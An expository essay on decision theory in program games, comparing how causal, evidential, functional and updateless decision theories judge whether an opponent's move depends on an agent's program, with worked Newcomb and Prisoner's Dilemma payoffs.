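# Coincidence and dependence between an agent's program and its opponent's behaviour

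## Programs as players, and what a decision theory compares

In a program game, each player is a computer program and may receive the other's source code, the text that determines how a program behaves. Suppose programs A and B play such a game once, and each must return "Cooperate" or "Defect". Both return "Cooperate". Would B still have cooperated if A had defected?

The match between the two moves does not show whether B's move depends on A's. B may be a one-line program that cooperates with everybody, in which case A could have done better by defecting. B may be a copy of A, and then it is hard to see how A could have defected without B defecting too. Or B's author may have written it to inspect A's code and cooperate only if the code passes some test. An agent in A's position needs to know which of these is true and to have a view on what it takes for B's move to depend on A's. Decision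 theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and values, contains rival accounts of that dependence. They agree about most everyday choices but disagree when one party can predict or duplicate another's reasoning.

### Two problems

The game that A and B played is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose separately, without communicating, and receive these payoffs (the row player's first):

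| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting rather than 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting rather than 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. Yet two players who both act on this argument get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

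Newcomb's problem has one agent and a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick imagined a being that has often predicted people's choices and, as far as the agent knows, has never been wrong about the agent's own. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing, and has left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

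| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take box B only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates because it pays exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column. But most people who two-box get $1,000, while most who one-box get $1 million.

In another version, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) credit to Drescher in *Functional Decision Theory*, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the most common view is that an agent who sees two full boxes should take both. They disagree because agents disposed to take both will almost always find box B empty.

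### Source code, input and output

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent as source code S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y, which is its decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X might be a statement of the payoffs together with the opponent's code, and Y a single word. In the transparent Newcomb problem, X includes the sight of two full boxes, and the predictor has to work out what S returns on that input whether or not S ever receives it, since a program's code fixes what it would return even on inputs that never arrive.

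There are two ways to find out what a program returns. One is to run it, which means carrying out its instructions on an input until it stops. The other is to read its code and reason about what it does. For example, a reader can see that a program whose only instruction is "return Defect" defects on every input, without running it. Reading can also establish general facts that no finite number of runs would, such as that two differently written programs return the same output for every possible input.

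Both methods can fail. Running an opponent may never finish, because some programs never stop, and two programs that each begin by running the other never return a move. Reading has a limit too. *Decision Theories*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that no program can correctly deduce the output of every other program. This follows from the proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, known as the halting problem. A well-built program that reads its opponent's code must therefore sometimes answer "Unknown". Many programs are still easy to read. If a program can work out from the code that its opponent always throws Rock, it should throw Paper instead of randomising.

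A deterministic program uses no randomness, so the same code on the same input always yields the same output, on any machine that is working properly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to arithmetic. Two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and they could not both be sound and give anything else. If a deterministic program returns "Cooperate" on some input, there is no possible world in which that program returns "Defect" on that input. (A program that does use random numbers fits the same description once the random numbers count as part of its input.)

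"If A had defected" seems to suppose that a fixed piece of code, given a fixed input, had returned something it cannot return. But a program that chooses by comparing its options has to evaluate such suppositions, because it has not yet computed its output.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual here is a statement about what would happen if some condition held, whether or not it does. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) use the word for propositions of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". They hold that a rational person weighing a major decision asks what would happen under each act she considers. She will perform at most one of these acts, so she has to evaluate the others hypothetically.

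Yudkowsky and Soares put this in a general formula. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o comes about in the hypothetical where she does a. Decision theories of this family share everything in the formula except the hooked arrow.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the arrow matters. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. This dominance argument has the same form as the argument for defecting, but it fails because whether he passes depends on whether he studies. A dominance argument works only when the outcomes listed along the top of the table do not depend on the choice, so anyone who uses one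 to recommend that a program defect is assuming that the opponent's move does not depend on the program's.

I don't think ordinary usage can settle the question, because competent speakers accept two uses of "if I were to". One can hold the past fixed. Box B is already full or already empty, so if I took only box B I would be $1,000 poorer than if I took both. Or one can reason backwards from the act to what must have led up to it, using what philosophers call a backtracking counterfactual. If I were to take only box B, the predictor would have foreseen that, and the box would be full. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), says that two-boxers like himself are persuaded only by conditionals that do not backtrack. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects that an undecided agent who thinks two-boxers almost always leave with a thousand has very good reason to assert that he would get only a thousand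 if he were to two-box.

### The evidential and causal formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills in the arrow with ordinary conditional probability. For an act a and the possible states of the world s,

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of s and a together divided by the probability of a. An EDT agent asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had done a. Applied to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the formula gives

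- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so EDT recommends one-boxing. There is a catch for an agent who is already certain what she will do. The act she is sure to avoid has probability zero, the division has no answer, and EDT cannot compare the two options.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that s would hold if the agent were to do a, with everything that a does not cause held fixed:

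U(a) = Σ P(a □→ s) · u(a, s).

The boxed arrow stands for the counterfactual that does not backtrack. One common way to compute it comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent takes her model of what causes what, sets the act by hand, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. The contents of box B are not downstream of her choice. If she gives probability p to the box being full, she keeps that same p for both acts:

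- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more for every value of p, so the predictor's 99% record does not affect the comparison. The theories agree when the boxes are transparent, because the agent has seen the million. Both formulas then assign probability 1 to the box being full, and two-boxing yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000.

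The same calculation works for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let q be the probability that the opponent's move matches the agent's, whichever move she makes. Under EDT, cooperation is worth 3q and defection is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q, so EDT recommends cooperating when q is above 5/7, about 71%. CDT uses a fixed probability p that the opponent cooperates. Cooperation is then worth 3p and defection is worth 1 + 4p, so CDT recommends defecting however alike the players are.

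CDT's advice looks bad against an exact copy, because two CDT agents collect only 1 each. The usual case against EDT is the smoking lesion problem, which imagines that smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. A simple EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refraining does nothing to protect her. (Some versions of EDT avoid this result, and the ones that Yudkowsky and Soares mention also two-box in Newcomb's problem.) So a correlation between an act and something desirable is sometimes a poor reason to act, and it is hard to say when.

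One-boxers also argue, more bluntly, that they end up rich. Lewis replied that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational, and that two-boxers never had a million to choose. He also tried to use the same argument against EDT by imagining a predictor who rewards whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. This fails because once the agent believes that a certain choice will bring a million, EDT recommends it, so the choice is not irrational by that standard. Lewis concluded that the argument was a standoff and that each side could consistently keep its view.

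A defender of CDT can concede that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, while still calling the act of one-boxing irrational. For example, a programmer who follows CDT and knows that a predictor will examine her code should submit a program that one-boxes, because her choice of code causes the prediction. But CDT applied inside the program, after the prediction, still favours two-boxing.

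### From replicas to programs

The philosopher David Lewis linked the two problems in a short paper, *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He restated the dilemma with Newcomb's sums of money. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand. Lewis reconciled these two conditions in steps.

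Lewis argued that the prediction does not have to come first, because all that matters is that the agent's choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could support one. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her situation and seeing what it does. The replica could be flesh and blood, but Lewis also allowed "a pattern of bits in a computer", beads on an abacus or marks on paper. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most readily available replica of one prisoner is the other prisoner.

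A replica does not have to be very reliable for EDT to favor declining the thousand. Suppose the agent thinks the process will be right with probability α if she takes the thousand and β if she declines it. Under EDT, taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,000,000, and declining it is worth β × $1,000,000. Declining is better when α + β exceeds 1.001, which means an average reliability above 0.5005. (The threshold of 5/7 is much higher because, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the gain from defecting is larger relative to the value of the other player's cooperation.) Lewis still thought it rational to defect, even for someone certain that the other prisoner would decide the same way.

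*Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (Woodward 2006) rejects Lewis's claim that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Lewis granted that two prisoners may be too unlike each other for the decision theories to conflict, though he was willing to call even that case a version of Newcomb's problem. The disagreement matters less for programs, because a replica can be an exact copy of the code and the likeness can be checked by reading it.

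From 2009 on, a group of writers, many of them on LessWrong, started from the assumption that the agent is a program. Dai asked what would follow if the agent's program, S, returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z. His answer began with the programs that call S on X, all of which would receive Y. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky developed a related theory, timeless decision theory, and the 2017 paper's functional decision theory is its successor.

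*Decision Theories* treats decision theory as a tournament. Programmers submit programs that meet one-on-one in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read its own code and its opponent's. Some opponents always cooperate, one may be a Newcomb predictor, and some may be exact copies of the program they face. A programmer collects only what her original entry wins, but the program cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy.

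## Four ways a match can arise, and what each decision theory lets vary

A program in such a tournament can meet opponents whose moves match its own for different reasons. Four short opponent programs illustrate the main reasons. Each receives two inputs, A and X. A is the program in the agent's place, and X is a text that describes the game and includes the opponent's code. The agent's program receives only X.

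```
fixed(A, X):
    return Defect

duplicate(A, X):
    the agent's own instructions, carried out on X

unused_simulation(A, X):
    move = A(X)
    return Defect

responsive(A, X):
    move = A(X)
    return move
```

The fixed opponent amounts to a sheet of paper marked "Defect". If the agent's program defects too, the match is an accident.

The duplicate contains the same instructions as the agent's program, but its author wrote them without having seen the agent's code. Both programs are deterministic and both work from X, so their moves always match. X is a printed text that stays the same even if someone replaces the agent's program at the last minute, so the duplicate never notices a replacement. (A duplicate that got an updated description of its opponent might notice, and might then move differently.)

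The opponent with the unused simulation runs the agent's program from start to finish, throws the result away and defects. The responsive opponent runs the agent's program and copies its move.

If the agent's program defects, all four opponents defect too, so one can't tell them apart by their moves alone. One has to ask what each would have done if something had been different, and there are several things one might change.

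### When an opponent responds

Let O(A) be the opponent's move when program A is in the agent's place and nothing else about the game changes: same opponent code, same X, same payoffs. The opponent *responds* if O(A) ≠ O(A′) for at least one pair of programs A and A′ that both stop on X. If O(A) is the same for all such programs, the opponent does not respond. (The condition about stopping is there because the unused simulation would hang on a program that never stops, and hanging should not count as a response.)

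The responsive opponent returns "Cooperate" for a program that always cooperates and "Defect" for one that always defects. The fixed opponent and the unused simulation lead to "Defect" for both. The duplicate returns whatever its instructions yield on X, and its instructions never mention A. So only the responsive opponent's answer depends on the program it faces, and the duplicate belongs in the same class as the sheet of paper.

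Under this definition, whether an opponent responds to the agent doesn't depend on how often their moves agree or on whether the opponent runs A. The duplicate always agrees with the agent but doesn't respond, while a program that runs A and returns the opposite move responds but never agrees. The opponent with the unused simulation runs A without responding, and another opponent could respond by reading A's code without running it.

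An opponent can also respond to features of a program other than its move. For example, an opponent that cooperates only with programs whose code has an even number of characters can treat two cooperating programs differently. Yudkowsky and Soares would call a game against such an opponent unfair, because it rewards agents for how they are built and not for what they predictably do. The responsive opponent listed above bases its choice only on A's move.

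### Subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory (FDT) draws the line differently, grouping the duplicate with the responsive opponent. It relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is two distant calculators working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and no signal passes between them, yet someone who sees one result can be fairly sure of the other. The chance of a fault, such as a cosmic ray hitting a circuit, weakens the link but does not remove it.

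They contrast this with a coincidence of colour. Suppose a calculator in Paris is pink and, by chance, so is one in Tokyo. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours match, but neither depends on the other or on anything both calculators compute.

Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe watches the Paris calculator and writes down what it displays. If the calculator had displayed something else, she would have written something else.

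Any two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to some of the same events, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the relation between their outputs requires a common origin. Someone who found two calculators doing the same sum on different sides of the universe might conclude that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Two species might likewise arrive at the same decision theory without any contact. One could describe the explanation for this convergence as a law of nature or a mathematical structure, but it need not be a cause.

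*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which concerns learning agents that form part of the environment they predict, does connect such similarities to causes. Its clearest case is also a pair of identical copies, and it extends the idea to agents that share only some subroutines. On this account, an agent's policy and its environment can have common causes, and an agent who is unsure which causes are at work will link her beliefs about her own actions with her beliefs about others' actions. The two accounts agree about two copies of one file, but they may disagree about the two species, or about a duplicate whose author never saw the agent's code, because it is hard to name a shared cause for the match in those cases.

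The moves of the duplicate and the responsive opponent subjunctively depend on the function that the agent's program computes. A match with the fixed opponent is like the two pink calculators. The unused simulation is a mixed case, because the opponent's simulation depends on the function but its move does not.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

An FDT agent imagines that her decision function returns something different. She then changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output and leaves the rest alone. She picks the act a that maximises

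EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(D(x) = a)) · U(o),

where D(x) is the output of her decision function on input x, and "do" stands for Pearl's way of setting a variable by hand. CDT has much the same formula, with the physical act in place of D(x). When an FDT agent faces the duplicate, her graph has arrows from D(X) to both players' moves, so setting D(X) to "Cooperate" makes both cooperate. A CDT agent's graph has no arrow from her move to the duplicate's.

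Yudkowsky and Soares take this graph as given, and say that working out such dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

The two theories also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who sees a full box B in the transparent Newcomb problem becomes certain that it is full and reasons from there. An FDT agent uses the sight of the boxes only to identify which output she is choosing, namely what her function returns on the input "both boxes are full". Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take both boxes if she saw that B was empty. Then FDT gives

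- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so she leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) reaches many of the same verdicts by different reasoning. *Towards a New Decision Theory* distinguishes two kinds of consequence when the agent's program S returns Y on input X. Computational consequences arise through programs that call S. Logical consequences include these, as well as any that arise through programs calling a different subroutine S′ that always returns the same output as S on the same input. The duplicate's instructions are such an S′. Dai's agent has a list of programs that it cares about and a utility for each way they might run. For each output it could return, it estimates how those programs would run, then returns the output with the highest expected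 utility.

Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, a problem in which an AI starts with $100. If a coin lands heads, someone asks for the $100. If it lands tails, a predictor called Omega pays the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the prediction is reliable, a program that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A program that refuses has $100 either way. An AI that learns the coin landed heads still counts the tails branch, because Omega's prediction there depends on what S returns on "heads", and so it pays.

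Dai later found a fault in this version, as the Alignment Forum's page *Updateless Decision Theory* recounts: a program that chooses one output at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose two copies receive the labels 1 and 2 and win only if they give different answers. The best answer for one label depends on what the same program returns for the other. The revised theory therefore chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a mapping f as

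EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the ways E in which the relevant programs might run, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The program finds the best mapping before it uses its input, and then returns what that mapping gives for the input.

FDT and UDT also differ in how they handle the supposition that a program returns a different output. The same Alignment Forum page quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's graphs and hopes for something closer to EDT, in which an agent uncertain about logical facts conditions on her output. This does not change the advice for the four opponents. The agent's program has one input, X, in each game, so choosing the best mapping is the same as choosing the best output.

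### Three things to vary

The theories disagree about the four opponents because they imagine different changes.

CDT uses the *counterfactual on the act*, which varies this physical move and holds fixed everything the move does not cause.

The *counterfactual on the output* supposes that the agent's program, wherever it runs, returned something different on this input. FDT and UDT use it.

The *counterfactual on the program* supposes that someone had replaced the agent with a different program before the opponent received A. The definition of responding uses it, and so does a programmer deciding what to submit.

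The table gives the agent's payoff for cooperating, then her payoff for defecting. In the last column, these are the payoffs for putting in a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Where a counterfactual holds the opponent's move fixed and that move could be either one, the table gives both 3 / 5, for an opponent that cooperates, and 0 / 1, for one that defects.

| Opponent | Vary the act | Vary the output | Vary the program |
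|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| **Duplicate** | 3 / 5 or 0 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 5 or 0 / 1 |
| **Unused simulation** | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| **Responsive** | 3 / 5 or 0 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |

Varying the output and varying the program give different results only for the duplicate. If the output varies, the duplicate's move varies with it, so the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the program varies, the duplicate keeps its old instructions and makes the same move regardless. A program that defects then scores 2 points more than one that cooperates if the duplicate cooperates, and 1 point more if the duplicate defects.

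Varying the act and varying the program give different results only for the responsive opponent. This opponent runs its own copy of the agent's program. The agent's physical move does not cause that copy's output, so CDT holds the output fixed and recommends defecting. (This reasoning is incomplete for an agent who suspects she may be the copy inside the opponent.) If the agent's program were replaced, the opponent would run the replacement, so the output could change.

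The unused simulation makes no difference in any column. The counterfactual on the output changes the run inside the opponent, but the opponent defects regardless. Another run of an FDT agent's function matters to her only if it affects her payoff. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT's verdicts, makes a similar point about a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion affects people's decision rules. Other people may share the agent's decision function, but their decisions are irrelevant to her, so FDT should recommend smoking, as CDT does.

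### Where evidential decision theory stands

EDT agrees with FDT about all four opponents when the agent knows the opponent's code. Suppose she is not yet certain what her own program will return. Given that she cooperates, the probability that the opponent cooperates is 0 for the fixed opponent and the unused simulation, and 1 for the duplicate and the responsive opponent. Given that she defects, the probability is 0 for all four. EDT therefore values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1 against the first two opponents, and cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1 against the other two. These values match the "vary the output" column.

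If the agent doesn't know the code, the two theories can disagree. Suppose she knows that her opponent is a sheet of paper but has not seen what is on it. Past records show that 90% of the programs that cooperated met a sheet marked "Cooperate", and 90% of those that defected met a sheet marked "Defect". Under EDT, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so EDT recommends cooperating. FDT recommends defecting because what is on the sheet does not depend on any run of the agent's program. (News about a match after both programs have run raises a related problem.)

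Knowing the code is not quite enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who must choose between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will flip her choice and she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she is sure that she would take the $100 only because of a cosmic ray, then under EDT she should take the $1.

The same thing can happen against a duplicate. Suppose an EDT agent is nearly certain that her program defects, and thinks that only a fault in her own machine could make her cooperate. The duplicate runs on another machine, so if she cooperates, it almost certainly still defects. EDT then values cooperating at about 0 and defecting at about 1. EDT agrees with FDT against a duplicate only if the agent's uncertainty is about what her code returns, not about whether her hardware will run it correctly.

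### One function called twice

A game's description can include a duplicate in two ways. The forum post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (ADT is a close relative of UDT) considers games written as programs that calculate the agent's payoff. The functions below take no input because the text X is built into them.

```
game_1():
    return payoff(agent(), agent())

game_2():
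    return payoff(agent(), other())
```

In game_2, the function `other` has a different name from `agent` but exactly the same source code.

The post defines a CDT agent as one that evaluates as much of the game as it can and replaces each function it cannot finish evaluating with an unknown. It assigns fixed probabilities to every unknown except its own output, and picks the output with the best expected payoff. It cannot find its own output by simulating itself, because the simulated agent would also have to simulate itself, and so on. The same regress stops it from simulating `other`, however much computing time it has.

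In game_1, both calls go to the same function, so both become the same unknown s. The payoff is payoff(s, s), which is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the CDT agent cooperates. In game_2, the second call becomes a separate unknown t with its own fixed probability, so defecting dominates and the CDT agent defects.

This agent has no way to establish that s and t are equal. The post adds a "Correlator" module to its UDT agent to compare pieces of source code and look for proofs that they return the same thing. Once the module has proved that `agent` and `other` return the same move, game_2 reduces to game_1 and the agent cooperates in both. In Dai's terms, the second player's move is a computational consequence of the agent's output in game_1 and a logical consequence of it in game_2.

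But the two games could be physically identical, with one file running on two machines in each. If so, this CDT agent's choice depends on whether someone described the file as one function or two. A causal decision theorist can avoid this by holding that the agent controls only one physical run. Both games then contain two runs, and CDT defects in both. A reader of the post raised this difficulty by asking whether a defecting agent in game_1 arbitrarily picks one of the calls as "myself".

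The post's version of CDT also differs from the table on the responsive opponent. That opponent calls `agent` and returns the result, so its move is s, and the CDT agent cooperates with it. The agent defects against the other three opponents, so all four of its choices match the "vary the program" column.

### Arguments over what to vary

Those who would vary only the act argue from what the agent can still change when it chooses. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under FDT, the person should not pay, because someone who wouldn't pay would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz replies that avoiding the threat is no longer an option. The same reasoning applies to the duplicate. It is already written, the agent's act can't change what it returns, and the agent gets more by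 defecting whether the duplicate cooperates or defects. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from premises the other accepts.

He also separates the question of what to choose from the question of what kind of agent to build. An engineer who wants cooperation does not need FDT, because she can build a CDT agent that cares about the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, an agent that values both players' payoffs equally counts mutual cooperation as 6, one-sided defection as 5 and mutual defection as 2. Cooperating then dominates, because it gives 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. This agent achieves mutual cooperation with its duplicate, but it also cooperates with the fixed opponent and gets 0 for itself where it could have had 1.

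In Schwarz's procreation example, the counterfactual on the output extends to whether the agent exists at all. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that he would never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his position would decline and have a better life. How much this counts against FDT depends partly on whether father and son gave the same function the same input, since they were different people living at different times.

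The case for varying the output begins with an objection to CDT's hypothetical scenarios, in which the agent's move changes while her duplicate's stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They add that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so the dominance argument gives CDT no independent support. Removing that support does not show that the agent ought to let the duplicate's move change.

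A version of the Death in Damascus problem is a stronger challenge to CDT. Death collects people according to an appointment book that perfectly predicts where they will be. An agent in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. She can also pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, she has an even chance of living.

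Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent turns the coin down because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she thinks Death will be in Damascus with probability q, she calculates a survival chance of q for fleeing and 1 − q for staying, and the larger of these is already at least one half. So she refuses to pay a dollar for a 50% chance of survival, although she believes she will certainly die without it. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem blame a predictor who rewards irrationality, but that is harder to do here because without the coin Death kills everyone, whatever their decision theory.

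An advantage of varying the program is that such a change could happen. A deterministic program cannot return a different output on the same input, but people often replace programs, and a tournament organiser could run both versions and compare their scores. Schwarz wonders why FDT doesn't use a supposition of this kind, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", to avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood.

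One difficulty is deciding how many programs to replace. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds causal models in which an agent's decision theory is a variable. He judges a theory by what would happen if someone imposed it on a whole population, for example through education. If the duplicate belonged to that population, the theory would be imposed on it too, and the agent would get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, as she does when the output varies.

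The timing of the replacement also matters. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a program that will play against a perfect copy of itself. Someone who can rewrite the original after the copying but before the game should make it defect, but someone writing the code that both copies will share should make it cooperate. The duplicate in the table was written independently of the agent's code, so no change to the agent's program would have affected it, whenever the change was made.

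Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT, called FDT′, that varies the decision function. An FDT′ agent imagines using each of a list of other decision functions in place of her own function d, and does what the best of them would do. They object that in Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled d, so if the agent imagines only that she herself uses another function, the prediction no longer matches her act. To restore the match, she must also imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like the other function, and that brings back the impossible supposition.

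The objection rests on the assumption that the match should survive a change to the agent's program. In the actual game, the duplicate runs this particular code and is also a copy of the agent. These facts cannot both stay true once someone replaces the agent's program, so the analysis can hold only one of them fixed. The "vary the program" column holds the opponent's code fixed, as the definition of responding requires. Holding the likeness fixed would give 3 and 1.

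*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, also points out that imagining a different agent in the same situation requires first dividing the world into the agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world cannot simply observe how the remainder depends on what fills the hole. The rules of a program game supply the hole by stating which file is the agent's entry, but the agent's program still has to work out what the opponent would do if that entry were different.

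In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) uses a related test, based on what an agent would commit to in advance, to separate predictors from genes. A CDT agent would bind herself in advance to one-boxing, for the same reason that a CDT programmer would submit a program that one-boxes. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a variant of the smoking lesion, in which a gene causes both gum-chewing and fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum itself lowers the death rate, from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it, so a CDT agent has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, even though most people who chew it die.

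*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* treats FDT and similar theories as answering a question about commitment, and says their long dispute with CDT and EDT arises because CDT and EDT answer a different question. That reading fits the responsive opponent, since a CDT agent would commit to cooperating before the opponent ran her program. It does not fit the duplicate, because a CDT agent would refuse to make a commitment that had no effect on a program someone else had already written. An FDT agent cooperates with the duplicate anyway, and her reason cannot be anything that a commitment would cause.

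## Learning of a match after both programs have run

An FDT agent cooperates with a duplicate because she has read its code and knows that the same instructions will produce both moves. Someone who has already worked out what both players do could instead tell her only that their moves match, without telling her why.

Yudkowsky described a case of this kind while answering a problem from Gary Drescher. Drescher published part of their exchange in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), and they continued it in the comments.

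### A sheet of paper marked "Defect"

In Yudkowsky's case, Omega truthfully tells the agent that she makes the same move in the Prisoner's Dilemma as agent X. Omega knows this because it has simulated both and compared the results. X is a sheet of paper marked "Defect", but the agent has not seen it.

Under EDT, she should cooperate. If the report is true, X's move matches hers, so she gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. The report can outweigh strong evidence about the sheet. Suppose she was 99% sure before the report that the sheet was marked "Defect", and one in 10,000 of Omega's reports is wrong. Given the report and her cooperation, the probability that the sheet is marked "Cooperate" rises from 1% to about 99%, so her expected payoff under EDT is about 2.97 for cooperating and about 1 for defecting.

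Yudkowsky defects. He points out that two players can make the same decision for unrelated reasons, and that if he had cooperated, X would have done nothing differently. The counterfactual on the output also favors defection. If the agent's program had returned "Cooperate", Omega's simulation of it would have too, but the sheet would still have been marked "Defect", so Omega would have had no match to report.

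Scores over many games support him. Suppose half the sheets are marked "Cooperate" and half "Defect". Before each game, Omega works out what the agent's program would do if told that the moves match. If that move would match the sheet, Omega reports the match. Otherwise it stays silent.

| Program | Sheet marked "Cooperate" | Sheet marked "Defect" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates on the report, defects on silence** | report, 3 | silence, 1 | 2 |
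| **Always defects** | silence, 5 | report, 1 | 3 |

In the games where Omega makes its report, the first program gets 3 and the second gets 1. EDT relies on this comparison, but the second program does better over all the games. Cooperating in response to the report affects which games come with a report, but not how many sheets are marked "Cooperate".

### Does the reason for the match matter?

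One commenter on Drescher's post replied that the reasons for the correlation don't matter once the agent knows about it. Omega's report rules out the outcomes in which the players make different moves, which leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better.

Another commenter answered with a comparison in which Omega says that your answer will be the same as the Nth digit of pi. You can't choose the digit by choosing your answer, even though you know for certain that the two will match. A third gave an example from contract bridge, where an opening bid of two clubs signals a good hand in one bidding system but not in another. A player whose partner opens with two clubs does not switch systems in the hope of improving the partner's hand.

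These answers show that a certain match need not give the agent any control. They don't show that she should defect when she is unsure what X is, since X might be a duplicate. Suppose X is a duplicate with probability p and is otherwise the sheet marked "Defect". If the agent varies her output, the duplicate's move varies with it and the sheet stays as it is:

- cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- defect: 1p + 1(1 − p) = 1

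So she should cooperate when 3p exceeds 1, or p exceeds one third. Under EDT, given a report that is certain to be true, she should cooperate however small p is, because a match with "Cooperate" would prove that X was a duplicate. Under CDT, she should defect whatever p is.

The p in this calculation has to be her estimate from before the report. A duplicate matches her whatever she does, but the sheet matches her only if she defects, so how much the report changes her estimate depends on how likely she thought she was to defect. If p was 1/4 and she thought she was equally likely to cooperate or defect, the report raises it to 2/5, which is above the threshold. But she can't use the raised figure to evaluate both outputs, because if her output had been different, there might have been no report.

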